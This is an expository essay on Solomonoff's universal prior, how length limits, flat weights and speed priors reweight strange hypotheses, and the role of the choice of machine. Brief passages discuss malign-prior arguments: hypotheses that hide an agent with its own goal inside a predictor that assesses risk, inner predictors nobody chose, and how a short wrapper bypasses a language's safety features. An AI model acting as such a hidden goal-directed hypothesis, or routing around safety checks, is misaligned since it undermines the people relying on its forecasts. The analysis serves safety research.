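# Resource-Bounded Universal Priors and the Weight They Give to Implausible Hypotheses

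## Universal priors and how evidence reweights hypotheses

A universal prior is the probability distribution over data that results from feeding random bits to a general-purpose computer as its program. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 to address an old problem in inductive reasoning. Bayes' rule describes how to revise probabilities when evidence comes in, but not which hypotheses to start from or how much probability to give each. Solomonoff's prior includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight.

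Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the two parts of this proposal to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Occam advised keeping only the simplest. The universal prior keeps them all and ranks them by simplicity. It keeps them all because a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence follows. Suppose an ornithologist spreads her belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens, from 0 to 1. Each exact value, including 1, then has probability zero, so after a million black ravens she is still certain that some raven is not black. If she had placed half of her prior on the exact value 1, a hundred black ravens would have brought her to about 99% confidence that all ravens are black. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that every possible hypothesis,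 however unlikely, needs a prior above zero. That includes strange hypotheses, such as that the observed world is a simulation or that it will end on a particular day.

### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine on its tape, much as an ordinary programming language can express any algorithm. The kind most useful for prediction reads its program from left to right and writes its output bit by bit, never erasing any of it. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang suggests thinking of the output as the history of a universe in binary code and the program as the instructions that generate it.

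Let x be the string of bits observed so far. A program whose output begins with x agrees with every observation to date, and what it prints next is its prediction. Now choose the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A given program p, of length |p| bits, comes up with probability 2^−|p|, and the chance that the machine's output begins with x is the sum

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, over all programs p whose output begins with x.

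The sum counts only programs that need all of their bits to print x, since it would otherwise count the same coin tosses twice. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also interprets M(x) as very nearly the fraction of all bit strings of some great length that make the machine print x. Short programs have a large share because many long strings begin with them, and shortening a program by one bit doubles its share.

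Scientific hypotheses usually give probabilities, whereas a program of this kind prints one definite sequence. A program can still represent a probabilistic hypothesis by using the remaining random bits as a source of chance. Hutter shows that M equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted average over all the probabilistic hypotheses that a machine can approximate from below, where each hypothesis h has weight 2^−K(h).

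The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string or hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string or expresses the hypothesis on a fixed universal machine. By the invariance theorem, switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant that depends only on the two machines.

That constant is roughly the length of a translator from one machine's language to the other's, and it deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, observes that it becomes unimportant only if both machines are fixed before the data grows. For any given string, one can choose machines that make the difference in description length as large as one likes, and a difference of twenty bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

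Lang points out that a hypothesis must also reproduce the observations of a particular observer, so its program has to describe the universe and specify the observer's location in space and time. Both add to the program's length. Even a universe with very simple laws may need a long program if the observer's location takes many bits to specify.

### Posterior odds

Take two hypotheses h and g with prior weights w(h) and w(g), and write h(x) and g(x) for the probabilities they gave to the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the matching probability and then divides all the results by one common total. In a ratio the total cancels:

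w(h | x) / w(g | x) = [w(h) / w(g)] × [h(x) / g(x)].

The left side is the posterior odds. If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, then h(x) = g(x), the last factor is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however many observations the data contains.

To illustrate the formula, suppose we consider only five of the short programs a machine can run. "Ones" prints 1s forever. "Zeros" prints 0s forever. "Alternate" prints alternating 1s and 0s, starting with 1. "Coin" copies the rest of the random input to the output, so it represents the hypothesis of a fair coin. "Switch" prints eight 1s and then only 0s, and it is the longest program because it has to store the number eight. The data are a run of 1s, and the table gives each program's percentage of the total weight.

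| Program | Length in bits | Before any data | After one 1 | After two | After five | After eight | After nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 2 | 32.7 | 55.2 | 84.2 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 99.9 |
| Zeros | 2 | 32.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate | 3 | 16.3 | 27.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 3 | 16.3 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Switch | 6 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0 |

Zeros and Alternate drop out at their first wrong bit. Coin allows every sequence, but it gives each observed bit a probability of only one half, so its weight relative to Ones halves with each bit. Switch is four bits longer than Ones, so it starts at odds of 1 to 16 against Ones, and those odds are the same in every column up to the eighth bit. No observation has favoured Switch over Ones, but its share of the total almost triples, from 2.0% to 5.9%, because its other competitors have lost weight.

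The ninth bit eliminates Switch. But the full universal prior contains a program of this type for every place where the switch could happen, and Hutter's proof shows how much weight these programs have by putting a short routine in front of any program that has printed the data so far. The routine runs that program up to place n and prints the opposite symbol there. It has to contain the number n, which takes about K(n) bits. After an unbroken run of 1s, M therefore gives a 0 at place n a probability of about 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor.

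For most n this probability is no more than 1/n, which is close to Laplace's classical estimate. Laplace assumed the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days and put the chance of its failing to rise on the next at 1 in 1,826,215. The probability under M is much higher for round numbers. Day 2^20 is easy to describe, so M gives more probability to a catastrophe on that day than on an ordinary day near it. Hutter admits that this looks odd but does not call it absurd, and cites the software failures that people anticipated for 1 January 2000. The sum of these probabilities over all dates is finite, so large spikes cannot be frequent.

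Data can eventually test a program like Switch, because its predictions diverge from those of ordinary physics on a set date. Another program might compute a quite different world, in which a computer simulates ours, and print exactly the bits that ordinary physics would lead us to observe. This program and the one for ordinary physics agree on every bit, past and future, so no experiment can change the odds between them. If the simulating program is ten bits longer, the odds against it stay at 1,024 to 1. If it is ten bits shorter, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in its favor, however strange its hypothesis and however much evidence we collect.

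When two hypotheses make the same predictions, data cannot change their relative odds, so those odds always depend on the choice of machine. Defenders of universal priors often answer the objection that this choice is arbitrary by saying that data will eventually outweigh the constant in the invariance theorem. That is a fair answer only for hypotheses that make different predictions.

### The general error bound

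Tolerating all these hypotheses is reasonable because they reduce predictive accuracy only slightly. The usual measure of accuracy is log loss, which is log₂(1/q) bits when a predictor gave probability q to the bit that occurred. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, a predictor's total loss over a string x is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to x as a whole.

Let m be a mixture, which means that m(x) is the sum of w(h) × h(x) over all the hypotheses in some class. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

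m(x) ≥ w(h) × h(x).

Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

log₂(1/m(x)) ≤ log₂(1/h(x)) + log₂(1/w(h)).

The left side is the total loss of the mixture, and the first term on the right is the total loss of h. The mixture therefore loses at most log₂(1/w(h)) bits more than h over all time. Under the universal prior, w(h) is about 2^−K(h), so this bound is about K(h) bits. As Sterkenburg stresses, the bound holds on every sequence. It doesn't assume that h is true or that the data come from a random process.

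Further assuming that the data come from a computable hypothesis, Hutter proves that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and that their total squared error is at most proportional to K of that hypothesis. He also shows that no other reasonable prior improves the bound by more than a constant. The derivation does not require the universal prior, and *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) applies it to any countable class of hypotheses with any positive weights. For a finite list of hypotheses with equal weights, the bound is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, or about twenty bits for a million.

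In the toy example, Ones has a weight of 1/4, so the ceiling relative to it is two bits. After eight 1s, the mixture has lost 1.91 bits and Ones has lost none. (These figures treat random tapes that start none of the five programs as printing nothing.) Now suppose the ninth bit is 0, as Switch predicts. Switch has a weight of 1/64, so the ceiling relative to it is six bits. The mixture's total loss is now 5.98 bits, which is within the ceiling, but 4.07 of those come from the ninth bit alone. Hutter warns that bounds on the total loss don't guarantee anything about the next observation, so they offer limited comfort to someone who cares mainly about one high-stakes prediction.

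The bound on total errors also tends to overstate how many errors are still to come once some data have been observed. Hutter gives the example of a camera that repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows on the order of a million errors. A second bound, on future errors only, depends on how many more bits it takes to describe the true hypothesis given the observations. After the picture has been seen once, this number is very small.

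Both bounds concern predictions, regardless of which programs have the weight. A posterior with almost all its weight on a simulating program satisfies them as well as one with almost all its weight on a program for ordinary physics, if the two programs print the same bits.

### Three senses of weight

People arguing about strange hypotheses often conflate three questions that can have very different answers: how much weight a hypothesis has before the evidence, how much it has afterwards, and whether that weight is enough to change a decision.

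The weight of a hypothesis before the evidence depends on program length and on the machine. It can be measured either as 2^−K, which counts only the shortest program, or as the sum of the weights of all the programs that express the hypothesis. Lang shows that for hypotheses the two measures need not agree, even up to a constant factor, because a hypothesis may have no short program but an enormous number of longer ones. The overall predictions agree up to a constant under either measure, but anyone who states the prior weight of a particular hypothesis should say which measure they are using.

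Evidence can greatly raise or lower a hypothesis's probability without changing its odds against a particular rival. Switch rose from 2.0% to 5.9% while its odds against Ones stayed constant. A low prior is therefore poor evidence of a low posterior, because most of the other hypotheses in the class also start with low priors and the data eliminate nearly all of them.

The stakes determine whether the remaining weight matters for a decision. In an example from Hutter's 2001 paper, carrying an umbrella incurs a loss of 0.3 units if the day is sunny and 0.1 if it rains, while wearing sunglasses incurs no loss in sunshine and a loss of 1 in rain. The umbrella is the better choice when the probability of rain exceeds one quarter. Sunglasses therefore remain the better choice if a hypothesis raises the probability of rain from 5% to 10%, but a hypothesis that raises it from 24% to 26% makes the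 umbrella better.

The same reasoning applies to the toy example, where the mixture gives a probability of about 6% to a 0 after eight 1s. Someone who would lose one unit if he were unprepared for a 0, and who can prepare at a loss of 0.05 units, should prepare. Without Switch in the class, the probability would be about 0.1%, and he should not. Switch's weight of 5.9% therefore changes the decision here, though it would not with the losses in the umbrella example. In the rest of the discussion, a posterior weight is non-negligible when it is large enough relative to the leading hypothesis to change a prediction or a decision. By that standard, a hypothesis with half of the posterior may be negligible for a forecaster if it predicts exactly what its main rival predicts. It can still matter to an agent if the two hypotheses differ about what the agent's actions bring about.

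### Why nobody can compute M

Computing M(x) exactly would require knowing, for every program, whether it will ever print x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything and others never print at all, and Turing's result on the halting problem rules out any general procedure for telling them apart. One can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for more steps and adding 2^−|p| each time a program p prints x. The total never falls and converges to M(x), but one never knows how far below M(x) it still is. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two values of M, and Sterkenburg notes that a later estimate of the ratio may be further from the truth than an earlier one.

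No computable predictor, however clever, can keep its excess loss finite against every computable rival, as M does. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor on the bits so far and appending a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less, then repeating. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step of this sequence. But the sequence is computable, because the predictor is, so some program prints it and loses nothing. That program need not be long, since it consists of the predictor and a brief instruction to take the less favoured bit.

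Hutter follows Solomonoff in treating M as a gold standard that practical methods, such as data compressors, crudely approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable approximation loses the one property that made M special, its success on all computable data, and that the advice to approximate M does not specify which approximation to prefer. Sterkenburg seems to be right on this point. Any version of the universal prior that a person or machine can use leaves out some computable hypotheses, and how it is limited determines which ones.

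One can limit the length of programs, their running time, or the number of hypotheses. A length limit, N, admits only programs of at most N bits. These are finite in number, but some may run for ever, so a length limit alone does not make the sum practicable. Adding a time limit, T, which stops every program after T steps, reduces the calculation to a finite, though usually enormous, enumeration. (The speed prior is a softer alternative that gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, without a hard cut-off.) To limit the number of hypotheses, one can list them explicitly and assign their weights by hand. Any hypothesis absent from the list has a prior probability of zero, like the exact value 1 in the ornithologist's first prior, and no evidence can raise it.

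The derivation of the error bound still holds under each of these limits, since the only facts it uses about h are that h belongs to the class and has weight w(h). It gives no bound for a hypothesis that the limit has excluded.

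## What a limit on program length does to the weights

There are two natural ways to weight the programs that survive a length limit of N bits. One is to keep the usual weight of 2^−|p| for each program p and rescale. The other is to give every string of exactly N bits the same weight and run whatever program it contains. Both methods produce the same prior on the usual kind of machine, even though only the first explicitly favours short programs.

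### The usual weights, cut off at N bits

Weights can serve as probabilities only if their sum is finite. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if every string were a valid program with weight 2^−n, each length would contribute 2^n × 2^−n = 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. *Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem* (2018) gives the standard remedy, a prefix-free language, in which no valid program is the beginning of another. The weights then add up to at most 1.

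A length limit removes part of that total, leaving a remainder W. Dividing each surviving weight by W, which is called renormalisation, makes the weights add up to 1 again. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018), a paper on agents that plan with a universal prior, does the same after excluding programs that are invalid for other reasons. It notes that this is equivalent to drawing programs at random until one is admissible. Renormalisation multiplies every surviving weight by 1/W, so the odds between any two surviving programs stay the same.

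In the toy example of five programs, a limit of five bits removes only Switch, the program that prints eight 1s and then 0s. After eight 1s, Ones then has 99.8% of the weight instead of 93.9%, and Coin has 0.20% instead of 0.18%. The odds of Ones to Coin are 512 to 1 with or without the limit. If the ninth bit is a 1, the limit has improved the prediction, because Switch wrongly predicted a 0. If the ninth bit is a 0, Coin is the only remaining program that gave a 0 any probability, and the mixture loses about ten bits on that observation instead of 4.07.

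The weight that a limit removes depends on the gap between N and the length of the shortest program that fits the data. For programs that print a string x and then halt, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) proves that, once x is known, those at least k bits longer than the shortest have a combined share of at most 2C × 2^−k, where C is a constant that depends on the machine. A limit twenty bits above K(x), the length of the shortest program for x, therefore removes at most C/524,288 of the posterior. The bound rests on the coding theorem. As stated in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the theorem guarantees that the total weight of all programs for a string is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest.

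The guarantee covers strings, but it may not hold for hypotheses. As Lang pointed out in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a hypothesis may have no short program but a great many long ones. Suppose 1,024 programs of 30 bits express one hypothesis and a single program of 20 bits expresses another. Each hypothesis has a total weight of 2^−20, but a limit of 25 bits removes the first entirely and leaves the second untouched, so truncation can change the odds between hypotheses even though it preserves the odds between surviving programs.

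A length limit that is loose for a short record may also become tight as the record grows. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, bound the loss of the universal prior on data from a statistical model with adjustable parameters. In the ordinary case, the bound includes half a bit per parameter for every doubling of the number of observations, which is roughly the number of bits needed to state the parameters precisely enough to make full use of the data. After a million observations, this comes to about ten bits per parameter. A program that writes out the parameters of a 100-parameter model would then need about 1,000 bits for them alone, and a limit below that would force it to use less precise values.

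### Equal weight for every N-bit string

Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable implies Learnable*, derives the usual weights from a prior that has no explicit preference for short programs. He takes a prefix-free machine and pads each program to N bits by adding arbitrary bits at the end, which the machine ignores. A program of length L has N − L bits to fill, so it appears at the start of 2^(N−L) different strings. If all 2^N strings have equal weight, the program's share is

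2^(N−L) / 2^N = 2^−L.

Suppose the limit N is 20 bits. An 8-bit program leaves 12 bits free, so 4,096 of the 20-bit strings begin with it. A 12-bit program leaves 8 bits free, so 256 strings begin with it. The shorter program therefore has 16 times the weight of the longer one, as it does under the usual prior. A hypothesis has at least the weight of its shortest program, 2^−L, where L is that program's length in bits, and more if other programs within the limit also express it.

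Some N-bit strings contain no complete program, and Balduzzi assigns these an empty output. If we discard them and renormalise, we get the truncated prior again, so the two designs agree exactly on such a machine at any finite N. As N grows, both approach the universal prior. Learning also reduces to counting strings. The predictor discards each string whose output disagrees with the data and predicts by drawing at random from the rest.

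Padding works differently for programs that use chance. Troiani and Murfet separate deterministic programs from samplers, which read their own code and then treat the rest of the input as random bits. Coin is a sampler with three bits of code, so a 20-bit string leaves it only 17 tosses to copy. The difficulty is general, because strings of N bits can produce at most 2^N different outputs of a given length. At most one in 1,024 sequences of N + 10 bits therefore has an N-bit program that prints it. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, an online essay on induction with limited resources, warns that with a lot of data, finding even one program that reproduces all of it becomes too hard, making the method useless. Letting programs print probabilities instead of definite bits solves this, since Coin can then give a probability of one half for any number of tosses without getting longer.

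The padding argument also assumes that the machine ignores every possible suffix. Imafuku (2025), in *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine*, works out the weights without this assumption. He splits each program into a core, which does the computation, and a wrapper, such as comments or filler. Suppose the number of permitted wrappers grows by a factor of μ with each added symbol. If all programs up to a cut-off length get equal weight, the weight of a core of length L becomes proportional to μ^−L as the cut-off rises. Unrestricted binary padding gives μ = 2 and the usual prior. If the machine let only every other filler bit vary, μ would be √2, and the odds between the 8-bit and 12-bit programs would be 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. If it allowed just one filler of each length, μ would be 1 and short cores would have no advantage in the limit.

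### Whether the universal prior counts simplicity twice

*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, an online discussion, begins with the worry that the universal prior favours short programs twice, once through the number of their copies and again through the factor 2^−|p|. Equal weighting already favours short programs because a program of 1,000 bits has nearly 2^1000 variants of 2,000 bits, which differ only in "dead code" that never runs. Its prediction therefore seems to have an enormous advantage over that of a program that needs all 2,000 bits, even before any penalty for length.

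The factor 2^−|p| counts simplicity only once. The universal prior leaves out programs with unused bits at the end, and this factor accounts for them because it is the fraction of all long strings that begin with p. Counting every padded string with equal weight is therefore equivalent to counting each program once with weight 2^−|p|. Doing both would count simplicity twice and give a program of length L a weight of 4^−L. Imafuku makes the same point about his own construction, in which the wrappers produce the length penalty, so penalizing their length as well would count the redundancy twice.

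Dead code inside a program, before its end marker, does enter the sum, but it adds little. If marking off the dead code adds g bits to each 2,000-bit variant, each has a weight of 2^−(2000+g), according to one reply in the discussion. All 2^1000 variants together add 2^−(1000+g) to the original 2^−1000, which raises it by a factor of only 1 + 2^−g. According to another reply, the 2,000-bit rival can have dead code too, so the odds between the two programs hardly change.

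Equal weighting produces a preference for short programs, but Imafuku's result shows that the strength of this preference depends on which suffixes the machine ignores. Someone has to choose the machine, so the preference still rests on an assumption, contrary to what the person who asked the question concluded. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2022) argues on other grounds that the universal prior cannot justify Occam's razor. It contends that the apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption that computable methods can capture the data. A length limit makes the corresponding assumption much stronger, because some program of at most N bits has to predict the data well.

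### How a limit promotes a strange hypothesis

A limit on program length does not change the odds between the programs it keeps, so a strange program can gain on a better one only when the limit removes the better one.

Suppose 50 bits of data have come in and only three hypotheses are worth considering. "Law" describes the process that generates the data. It takes 18 bits to state and has lost 10 bits, because the process is slightly noisy. "Small world" describes a very simple world in which a machine roughly imitates our observations until its memory fills up at bit 64, then prints only 0s. It takes 12 bits and has lost 30. "Coin" treats each bit as a fair coin flip. It takes 3 bits and has lost 50, one per observation. (Realistic programs would be far longer, but only the differences in length affect the relative weights.) After the data, each hypothesis has a weight proportional to 2^−(length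 + loss).

| Hypothesis | Length | Loss on 50 bits | Sum | Share if N = 20 | Share if N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 18 | 10 | 28 | 99.994% | 0 |
| Small world | 12 | 30 | 42 | 0.006% | 99.95% |
| Coin | 3 | 50 | 53 | 0.000003% | 0.05% |

With a limit of 20 bits, the odds in favour of Law over Small world are 16,384 to 1, so the predictor gives very little weight to a change after bit 64. A limit of 16 bits excludes Law, and the predictor becomes almost certain that the data will turn to 0s after bit 64. Small world's share rises only because Law has been removed, not because it predicts any better. It is favoured over Coin by 2,048 to 1 under both limits, and both of their shares rise by the same factor of about 16,000. The data can still refute Small world, but only after bit 64, when relying on its prediction may already have caused harm.

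Under the limit, the most weight goes to the surviving program with the smallest sum of length and loss, whether or not its hypothesis is strange. If the class also contained a crude version of Law that took 12 bits and lost 30, that version and Small world would share the posterior equally, and at 10 bits the crude version would lead by 4 to 1. One would hope to find an ordinary, efficient predictor like this in second place. Small world wins here because, with these numbers, it has the smallest sum of the available approximations. Its shutdown adds no bits because it follows from the size of the imagined machine's memory. Adding a shutdown to an ordinary law would make the program longer, and the same law without the shutdown would beat it. Under misspecification, when the true process lies outside the class, the danger therefore comes from hypotheses whose strangeness makes them shorter.

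### Equal weights over a list of hypotheses

If the prior is instead limited to a list of m hypotheses, each with weight 1/m, the general error bound limits the mixture's loss relative to any one of them to log₂ m bits. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction*, an essay on steeper length penalties, explains such limits as an error budget. Whenever a hypothesis assigns an observation twice the probability the mixture did, the mixture loses one bit relative to that hypothesis, and the hypothesis's share of the weight doubles. A share that starts at 1/m can make at most log₂ m net doublings before it reaches 1.

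If the list consists of all N-bit strings, log₂ m is N. A program of L bits accounts for 2^(N−L) of those strings, which lowers its ceiling from N bits to L. Merging the duplicates so that each distinct hypothesis has an equal share would remove this advantage. On a list of half a million distinct hypotheses, an 8-bit hypothesis would then have a ceiling of about 19 bits instead of 8.

Such flat weights are possible only for a finite class. One participant in the double-counting discussion argues that, because the number of programs grows exponentially with length, any probability distribution over all of them has to fall at least exponentially, which makes 2^−|p| about the mildest penalty possible. This argument doesn't apply under a length limit, since any positive weights on finitely many programs have a finite sum. The preference for short programs is then optional, and strange hypotheses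 get much more weight without it.

Suppose a list contains ordinary physics and 1,000 variants of it, each of which ends the world on a different one of the next 1,000 days. With equal weights, the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that one of the variants is true, and each safe day rules out only one of them. On day 990, with ten variants left, the forecaster still gives odds of ten to one that the world will end within ten days. Under the usual weights, each variant, like Switch, needs extra bits to specify its date, here about ten, and perhaps ten more for a routine that ends the world. Each variant then has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and all 1,000 together have about a thousandth.

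Strange hypotheses can take much of the prior weight while barely raising the ceiling on total predictive loss. Adding the 1,000 variants raises it by only about ten bits. More generally, adding one strange variant of every hypothesis on a list doubles m and raises the ceiling by one bit, but puts half of the prior weight on the variants.

### Penalties steeper than 2^−L

If long programs cause the problem, one could penalise length more heavily. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* considers this for a predictor that assesses the risks of plans that other systems propose. The concern is that some of its hypotheses might consist of an accurate model of the world plus an agent with its own goal, and that adding the goal might take only one bit. Under the usual penalty, which halves the weight for each extra bit, such a hypothesis would have half the weight of the accurate model alone. Dividing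 the weight by 1,024 for each bit would reduce that to about a thousandth.

The steeper penalty also applies to every other bit. If the true hypothesis is 20 bits longer than a crude rival, it needs 200 bits of evidence to catch up instead of 20, so evidence that would have been enough to learn from may no longer be enough. The essay's deeper objection is that a steeper penalty makes the weights depend on an arbitrary choice about how to count programs. Suppose a program of L bits is followed by one bit that the machine ignores. We can count this as one program of L bits or as two programs of L + 1 bits. At the usual rate of 2^−L, the total weight is the same either way, because 2 × 2^−(L+1) = 2^−L. At a rate of 4^−L, counting it as two programs halves the total weight. A physical law that can be written equally well in many coordinate systems would lose weight this way for no good reason.

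In the discussion below *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, one participant gives a different reason for a steeper penalty, which is that it could help short probabilistic programs against long ones that store random data bit by bit. Another raises a different objection, that the winning program could itself implement an approximation to universal induction. Arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose a program of u bits predicts by mixing over other programs, giving a program of L bits the usual weight of 2^−L. If the outer prior instead uses 4^−L, a hypothesis of L bits has a penalty of 2L bits when the prior reaches it directly. Through the inner predictor, the penalty is 2u bits for the predictor plus at most about L bits for learning the hypothesis, which is the smaller total once L exceeds 2u. For u = 100 and L = 1,000, the penalty is 2,000 bits directly and at most about 1,200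 through the predictor. For long hypotheses, weight therefore shifts to an inner predictor that nobody chose, which largely cancels the steeper penalty.

The same participant adds that the inner predictor would tend to contain a "doomsday", a date at which it fails, because any approximation must stop calculating somewhere. The outer predictor could detect the mistake only after that date. A reply in the discussion is that nobody has shown this for every method of approximation. That seems right, because a short program can run for more steps with each new observation, so it need not have a fixed date at which it fails. An external limit on running time would prevent the program from adding steps in this way.

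### Why the choice of machine matters more

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu invents a programming language, python^10, that shows how a short addition to a program can avoid a penalty on its length. Outside quoted text, python^10 deletes every letter or digit that does not appear ten times in a row, reduces each run of ten to a single copy, and runs the result as Python. The five-letter command "print" therefore takes fifty characters. But Python's "exec" command runs quoted text as a program, and quoted text is exempt from the rule. A programmer can translate a Python program into python^10 by putting it in quotation marks and brackets after "exec", which takes 44 characters: forty for "exec" and four for the punctuation.

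A Python program with a letters and digits outside quotation marks and b other characters takes 10a + b characters in python^10 if written directly, and about a + b + 44 if run through exec. The exec version is shorter whenever a is at least five. It saves one character on a program that prints "Hello, world!" and almost 9,000 on a program with a thousand letters. Xu concludes that the shortest program for a task may take a roundabout route. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacks, they would give no protection, because nearly all the shortest programs would run ordinary Python code through exec. A length limit makes this worse because it excludes the long direct versions before the shorter exec versions.

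Without a limit, the 44 characters do little harm. They lengthen every program that goes through exec by the same amount, so the odds among those programs are the same as in Python. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* describes the corresponding factor between two universal priors as the probability of guessing the translator, which is 2^−c for a translator of c bits. This factor is never zero, so data can still outweigh it where predictions differ.

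A length limit can turn the factor into zero. With a limit of 500 characters, a 480-character Python program is allowed, but the same program takes 524 characters in python^10 and is excluded. In the example with Law and Small world, if the limit is 20 bits and we switch to a machine on which every program is three bits longer, Law grows from 18 bits to 21 and is excluded, while Small world grows from 12 to 15 and remains. Without the limit, the odds would still be 16,384 to 1 in favour of Law, but the limit gives Small world nearly the whole posterior, and no later evidence can raise Law's probability above zero.

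Raising the limit by c bits fixes this for any given pair of machines, since every hypothesis that fit within the old limit on the first machine then fits within the raised limit on the second. However, this multiplies the number of strings to examine by 2^c, and no single increase is enough for all pairs of machines, because a translation between two machines can be arbitrarily long.

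## What a limit or charge on running time does to the weights

A hard limit of T steps gives zero weight to any program that has not printed the data by then. A charge on running time leaves a slow program with some weight, but less than a fast program of the same length.

Suppose the time limit T is 1,000 steps. A program that needs 999 steps keeps its full weight, and one that needs 1,001 gets none. If we instead divide each weight by the running time, the odds between these two programs change by only 0.2%, but the odds of a ten-step program against a 999-step one rise by a factor of about 100. Like a length limit, a hard time limit preserves the odds between the programs it keeps, so it can promote a strange hypothesis only by removing a better one.

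A fixed limit of T steps also limits how much data a program can predict. Printing a bit takes at least one step, so no program can print more than T bits. Predicting further bits requires raising T or applying it to each bit separately. A per-bit limit still removes programs that need more and more steps for each bit. For example, it removes a program that takes k steps to print the kth bit at bit T + 1, however well the program predicted the earlier bits.

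### Levin's Kt and the FAST procedure

Leonid Levin's measure Kt combines length and time in a single number. Let t(p, x) be the number of steps that a program p takes to print x. Then

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p, x), over all programs p that print x.

Doubling the running time adds as much to this sum as lengthening the program by one bit. A 100-bit program that takes a million steps and a 110-bit program that takes a thousand steps both have a total of about 120.

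Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objects that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposes a prior based on a procedure called FAST, which an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, describes in detail. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of at most i bits, from the beginning, for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 2-bit program gets 256 steps, a 6-bit program gets 16 and a 10-bit program gets one. There are four strings of two bits and 64 strings of six bits, so each length gets 1,024 steps in all. Phase i therefore takes i × 2^i steps.

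Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and Schmidhuber gives it half the probability. His postulate is that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute should be inversely proportional to t. Within a phase, each program has its usual weight of 2^−|p|. The resulting speed prior is

S(x) = Σ 2^−i × S_i(x), over all phases i,

where S_i(x) is the sum of 2^−|p| over the programs that print x in phase i.

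### How weight depends on length and time

A program p first prints x in the phase where its allowance, 2^(i−|p|), reaches t(p, x). That happens when i is about |p| + log₂ t, which is the sum that defines Kt. The program prints x again in every later phase, so its total contribution is

2^−|p| × (2^−i + 2^−(i+1) + …) = 2 × 2^−|p| × 2^−i.

Substituting |p| + log₂ t for i gives a weight of 2^−2|p| / t, up to a factor of two. For example, a 10-bit program that takes 64 steps first prints x in phase 16 and contributes 2 × 2^−10 × 2^−16 = 2^−25 in total.

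Schmidhuber's prior therefore penalizes length twice. An equivalent coin-tossing procedure, GUESS, shows where the two penalties come from. It tosses a coin until heads comes up and, if that takes i tosses, sets a budget of 2^i steps. It then runs a program, tossing the coin for each bit that the program reads and halving the budget each time. The tosses produce a given program p with probability 2^−|p|. Because of the halvings, p can finish only if the original budget was at least 2^|p| times its running time t, and the chance of a budget that large is about 2^−|p| / t.

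The universal prior penalizes length only once, but here length is penalized a second time because the available time is divided among all the programs. Each extra bit of length therefore divides the weight by four. This is the same 4^−L rate that earlier made the weights depend on an arbitrary choice about how to count programs with ignored bits.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that Schmidhuber's prior has this form and propose a variant that charges for length once:

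S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x), over all programs p that print x.

S_Kt keeps two properties that justify the name "speed prior". First, the total probability of all strings that no program prints within t steps is at most 1/t. Second, if some program q prints the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps, then programs whose running times grow faster than f(n) have a share of the weight that falls toward zero as n increases. The proof bounds the weight of programs that take at least g(n) steps, relative to the weight of the fast ones, by 2^|q| × f(n)/g(n). If q has 100 bits, this bound is uninformative until g(n) is more than 2^100 times f(n), so it guarantees very little for a record of realistic length.

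A charge on running time also changes the odds between programs that make identical predictions. Data can never alter those odds under the universal prior, but under S_Kt the weights depend on how long each program takes to print the whole record. If one program takes n steps to print n bits and another takes n², the odds shift towards the faster one by a factor of n, which is a million after a million bits, even though nothing in the observations favours it. If both running times grow in proportion to n, their odds stay roughly constant.

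### What the speed priors can learn

If a program p prints the sequence x, then by definition S_Kt(x) is at least 2^−|p| / t(p, x), so its total log loss on x is at most |p| + log₂ t(p, x). For example, if p is 1,000 bits long and takes n² steps to print n bits, the loss after a million bits is at most 1,000 + 40 = 1,040 bits. Under Schmidhuber's prior the bound is about 2,040 bits, because that prior counts the program's length twice.

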